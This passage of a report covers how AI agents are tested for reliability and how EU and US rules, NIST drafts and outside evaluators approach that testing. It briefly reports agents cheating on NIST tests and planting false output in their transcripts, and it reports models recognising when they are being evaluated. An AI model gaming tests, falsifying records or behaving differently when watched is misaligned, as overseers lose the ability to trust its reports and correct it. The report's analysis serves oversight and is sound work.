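The last rule shows how a clinical requirement can change a metric. Suppose an appointment agent handles 1,000 calls, 20 callers mention chest pain, and the agent escalates 18 of those 20 calls. If it books the other 980 correctly, its overall success rate is 99.8%, but it has missed 10% of the calls that mentioned chest pain. A test that follows CHAI's rule would report that miss rate separately and fail the agent.

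CHAI has not reported a trial of the framework. In developing it, CHAI drew on members' experience with agents and on a literature review, which its *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* describes. CHAI invites users to submit evidence for or against each metric, so hospitals that adopt the framework now will help find out whether it works. They have reason to try it, since one health system found that agents built with approved low-code tools outnumbered uses that had passed formal review by about three to one.

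### Shared methods and shared test questions

These cases suggest that adopters would gain more from common methods, templates and metric definitions than from common test questions. Another bank couldn't reuse FinMate's synthetic alerts if its own records had different fields. But it could damage its test data in the same ways, pair accuracy tests with misuse tests, and match facts by the same method. IMDA has published a reusable method of this kind. It worked with Singapore Airlines and Resaro to test the airline's search assistant, and Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the approach as a reference for testers of similar applications.

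Shared definitions may be the easiest improvement to make. The AI Verify Foundation points out that "faithfulness" can mean that the source supports a statement, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose a summary makes ten statements, of which the source supports seven, contradicts one and doesn't mention two. The summary is 70% faithful by the first definition and 90% by the second, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either number.

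The main objection is that buyers can't compare suppliers without some common data. Two suppliers may define recall the same way and each report 95% on their own synthetic alerts, but one may have written easier alerts. Pilot participants asked for tests that give the same result when two testers examine the same system. IMDA hopes that standardisation will eventually support leaderboards for applications. Tabassi and colleagues also call for standardised reliability tests for agents.

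*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which the US standards agency NIST evaluated seven applications from five organisations using three set scenarios, one of which was meal planning. Common scenarios make applications easier to compare, but an application that plans meals well may not be good at helping money-laundering investigators.

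A large buyer can compare products without a public dataset. A bank could take 300 closed alerts, keep them secret from suppliers, and run every shortlisted product on them with the same grader. It should use the permissions and tools it plans to deploy, set thresholds in advance, report severe failures separately, and repeat the test when a supplier changes the model. With 300 alerts, a measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a product at 90% from one at 80%, but not from one at 92%.

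The FinMate test took about 150 hours, so testing three products could take about 450 hours if none of the work carried over. Small buyers, such as a clinic or small charity, can't spare that much time and will probably rely on whatever the supplier publishes. A hidden dataset for their sector, like the refund tasks that airlines could fund jointly, would help them even if it matched their own work imperfectly.

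## What regulators in Europe and the United States ask evaluations to show

The organisations in Singapore's pilot chose their own risks and thresholds. Authorities in Europe and the United States have set out what they expect of AI testing, but few of their documents are binding, and most concern advanced models rather than the products companies build on them.

### The EU's law and its voluntary code

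The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. This duty applies to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but normally not to an airline that uses one of their models to handle refunds.

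The Act doesn't specify the method in detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes one way to comply. A provider that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses on whether the provider follows it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

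Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter sets three scientific standards for model evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test itself. A test is reproducible if other evaluators can repeat it with the same data, code and settings and get a consistent result.

An evaluator who accepts all three still has to decide how often to run each task and how many mistakes a judge model may make. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers a preliminary list of practices that may help at each stage, from design to documentation. According to the European Commission, the code's signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by its AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on such details.

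The elicitation section of Appendix 3 comes closest to describing an agent test. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the section as saying that signatories must try not to underestimate a model or let it deceive them, and that their elicitation should match both the skill of people who might misuse the model and its expected use. They might do this by changing the scaffold, tools or computing power available to the model.

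These rules are mainly about finding out the most a model can do. The institute's review of developers' practice mentions pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That is the right measure of danger, because someone building a weapon may need only one success in five attempts. But an airline needs all five attempts to succeed, which is what pass^5 measures, so an evaluation could meet Appendix 3 and still give the airline very little information about reliability.

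According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories may run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points during development without meeting the appendix's requirements. They must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Signatories should also consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it, but the chapter applies to models and not to complete AI systems, which is a significant limitation for agents.

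### When the Commission runs the test itself

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models and can demand information and access to a model. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even if the provider has signed the code. It can do this to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.

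Reproducibility becomes more important once the Commission can check a company's results. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 2% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the Commission measures 10%. They could find the cause of the difference only if the developer had recorded the scaffold, the limits and how it counted unfinished runs. Singapore's and Korea's institutes got results that differed by more than this for one agent, even though they used the same tasks and grading criteria.

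The Commission also needs people who can run such tests. When it published the code, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. They also warned that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

The US standards agency NIST, which publishes voluntary guidelines, announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers both language models and agents. NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December.

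The draft has three stages:

1. **Define the objective and choose benchmarks.** The evaluator decides what to measure, then looks for tests that measure it.
2. **Run the evaluation.** The evaluator designs a protocol, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The protocol should balance comparability, external validity, cost and getting the best performance from the model.
3. **Analyse and report.** The evaluator estimates the uncertainty, shares details and data, and limits any claims to what the test supports. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

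The NIST draft gives more practical guidance than the EU code's three standards. It also matters for agents because NAAIMES (2026), the international network's best-practice document, does not cover agents and refers evaluators to the draft, among other sources.

But NIST's draft concentrates on capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who worked on the agent reliability study, points out that NIST's own risk management framework treats reliability as fundamental. The framework defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The draft discusses how many times to attempt each task, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also recommend the other tests from their study, and want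 evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average and to state whether a person will supervise the agent.

The comment promotes the researchers' own metrics, which have the weaknesses discussed earlier. But any evaluator can follow its most important recommendation, to repeat a task and report how much the results vary, without using those metrics.

After finding that agents cheated in its tests, NIST suggested that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. It also suggested that each benchmark have standard rules about what an agent may use. Such rules would help with the problem METR had in measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the result depended on how METR counted cheating.

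### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026 NIST started a programme specifically for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars:

- standards that industry leads, and US leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols that let agents work with other agents and services
- research on security and identity, so that other systems can tell which agent is acting and for whom

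NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says a lack of confidence in agents' reliability could hold back adoption, but none of its pillars covers reliability testing. The closest is a plan for security evaluations, which it says should help protocol designers and let consumers compare products. Security evaluations alone would not show that an agent is reliable, because an agent that is secure against attackers can still make mistakes such as refunding the wrong customer.

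NIST's work on identity could still limit the damage. *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, from Biometric Update, summarises the principles NIST published in October. An agent should have its own identity, the minimum access it needs, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. A person should step in when the stakes rise. For example, an airline could let an agent pay refunds of up to $200 and send larger ones to staff. The protected record would also make tests easier to trust, since agents in the Hugging Face incident had planted false output in their transcripts.

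That incident and others like it also led to federal guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, from technical controls to notifying the government. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use.) The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that undermines the limits set by its operator. Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions, and it defines near-misses separately, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices cover how to contain and investigate an agent, but not how to measure how often it goes wrong.

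NIST says its researchers are building automated checks that run inside an agent's workflow, test its outputs and keep an audit trail. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations design their own tests, much as Singapore's pilot did. NIST opened another draft for comment in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft addresses how much an AI system improves what a person can do, known as uplift, which is a different question from reliability.

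### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California has considered a registry to help people find AI auditors. Neither an audit requirement nor a registry determines how many times an auditor should run an agent or what counts as a failure. Those details have to come from the rest of the law, a technical standard or the auditor's own judgment.

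Annual audits also fit poorly with the pace of AI releases. If a developer releases a new model every three months and an auditor tests only the current one, the auditor misses three of the year's four models. An auditor could instead check whether the developer tests every model properly, but that requires an agreed definition of a proper test.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company could keep these general commitments without publishing how consistently its agents behave.

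The US government has more direct influence as a customer. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST will help the government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), choose benchmarks and test AI in real federal workflows. GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The clause doesn't name reliability, but the government could choose to include it.

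### Testing one claim: "this agent issues refunds without breaking policy"

Suppose a supplier makes this claim to an airline. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* proposes asking three questions about such a claim: what exactly is it, what did the test measure, and what evidence shows that the test supports it?

The claim needs to specify that the agent pays the refunds customers are owed and refuses the others, because otherwise an agent that refused every refund would pass. It also needs to include a failure rate and the set-up in which that rate applies, for example: "With the airline's own tools and permissions, the agent breaks the refund policy in fewer than 1% of conversations."

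With a perfect grader, 299 independent conversations without a violation would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the agent's violation rate is below 1%. If the grader detects only 80% of violations, an agent with a 1% violation rate would be flagged in only 0.8% of conversations, so the supplier would need 373 conversations without a flag. The report therefore has to include the grader's error rate.

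The mix of customers matters even more. Suppose the agent breaks the policy in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and in 15% of those where the customer pushes for an exception. If the second kind makes up 1% of test conversations but 10% of real ones, the violation rate is about 0.25% in the test and 1.6% at the airline, where the claim would no longer hold.

Each regime would require different evidence:

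| Regime | Status | Evidence that bears on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Act is binding on model providers; the code is voluntary | None about refunds; the provider tests its model for systemic risks |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | A clear objective, a suitable benchmark, the settings, the uncertainty and a carefully limited claim |
| NIST's identity principles | Voluntary | Limited access to payments and a log the agent can't change |
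| Federal incident practices | Voluntary | Records of unauthorised refunds and a way to stop the agent |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | An independent audit, if the law covers the company |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside assessment of the developer's safety practices |
| GSA's draft clause | Would bind contractors | Whatever the government finds in its own evaluation |

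One test report could supply much of this evidence. It would include the exact version of the system, the source of the tasks, the number of runs, the grader's errors, the violations by severity and the transcripts. A federal buyer could use this information to decide which parts to retest, and the airline's supplier could use it to meet most of the NIST draft. It would not help the model's developer comply with the EU code, because refund errors are not a systemic risk. The two companies could still share test software, and the EU chapter encourages signatories to share methods and infrastructure.

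The regimes may also classify the same refund differently. If an agent pays an ineligible customer simply because it ignored a rule, that could be a control incident under the federal practices if it is significant. National Law Review explains that the practices treat a payment caused by a hostile instruction hidden in an email as instructed, and so don't primarily count it as a control incident, even though the airline loses the same money. A report meant for several readers therefore has to record the cause of each violation as well as the total.

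### What evaluators can see, and how long they have

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access. On paper, the EU code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a comparable model has already proved safe or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what those evaluators should receive, including the model's internal signals, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

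As NPR reports, the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. A company that signs the code does commit to using them, with the two exceptions.

In practice, evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release and reduced the scope of its assessment, but it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

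Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blames AI companies' bargaining power for the poor terms outside evaluators get. Evaluators who refuse those terms may lose access altogether, so they can't easily fix the problem themselves. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

Giving outside evaluators more access to models would help with some problems. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, argues that outsiders need to examine a model's internals because models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo would benefit from such access, but the evidence that models recognise tests supports its argument. However, access to internals helps only if evaluators can interpret what they find.

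Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that major companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. The refund agent shows why access alone doesn't guarantee strong evidence. An evaluator with full access who sees no violations in 20 conversations can rule out only violation rates above about 14%. An outsider who can only talk to the finished product, but sees no violations in 299 realistic and accurately graded conversations, can rule out rates above 1%. Access is most valuable for questions that ordinary testing can't answer, such as whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

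### Who counts as independent?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR reports that the two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest.

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers, but it has disclosed that early access to models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives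 consider existing evaluators too close to the companies, and critics have also attacked some evaluators for links to the effective altruism movement.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that former employees of AI developers are well suited to judging their models. Experience with advanced models can help an evaluator notice a serious problem, but an evaluator whose career depends on a developer may hesitate to report it. Rules can address this conflict of interest more easily than they can create expertise. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, and evaluators could have a guaranteed right to publish.

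Readers can't work out from a disclosure alone how much a conflict of interest changed a result. They could learn more by checking the transcripts or seeing whether a second evaluator gets the same result. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall".

Developers have the largest conflict of interest. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that make and sell AI also help design its evaluations, then use the results for marketing and as evidence about regulation. Eric Syphard of Booz Allen, which evaluates AI for clients, complained to Axios that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out how much a model's responses vary. His firm would gain from demand for broader tests, but the Princeton researchers, who don't sell tests, make much the same criticism.

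White House officials have so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself. One official told Axios that the companies know best what the government's voluntary framework requires, and can slow down their own models if they are worried. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks voluntary transparency is good but insufficient, because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

### Should regulators write tests into rules now?

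When regulators wait for better tests, developers decide what to measure and how long outsiders get to check it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US law on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already provides the authority for more rigorous, ongoing evaluation, so governments need not wait for new laws.

The case against regulating early is that the tests may be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who helped lead the drafting of the EU chapter, said that evaluations become less accurate as their scope grows from a model to a system to several agents. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a sudden legal requirement could produce many poor audits.

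Rules can make a weak test worse, because people tend to optimise for a metric instead of the goal behind it. For instance, a regulator that set a maximum rate of improper refunds could encourage suppliers to build agents that refuse valid claims. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that this problem, known as Goodhart's law, is especially severe for AI because models can detect that they are being evaluated and for what purpose.

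A named test can also become outdated before the rule that requires it is reviewed. OpenAI endorsed and then abandoned two SWE-bench tests in under two years, while the chairs of the EU chapter suggested reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. If the code had required either test, companies might have had to keep reporting scores that the test's former supporters considered misleading.

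General standards such as internal validity last longer than rules that set specific tasks and pass marks, but they are harder to enforce because a company can easily claim to meet them. Regulators could avoid both problems by leaving tasks and pass marks out of the rules and requiring companies to report the number of runs, the grader's errors and the severity of failures. This information remains useful when a benchmark goes out of date. A developer could still choose easy tasks, so the evaluator should choose some of the tasks and keep those secret.

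Regulators could also set minimum conditions for evaluators now, including enough time and the right to publish. A minimum of twenty business days may be wrong, and some tests will need longer, but that number would be easier to correct than a flawed benchmark that companies had already trained their models to pass.
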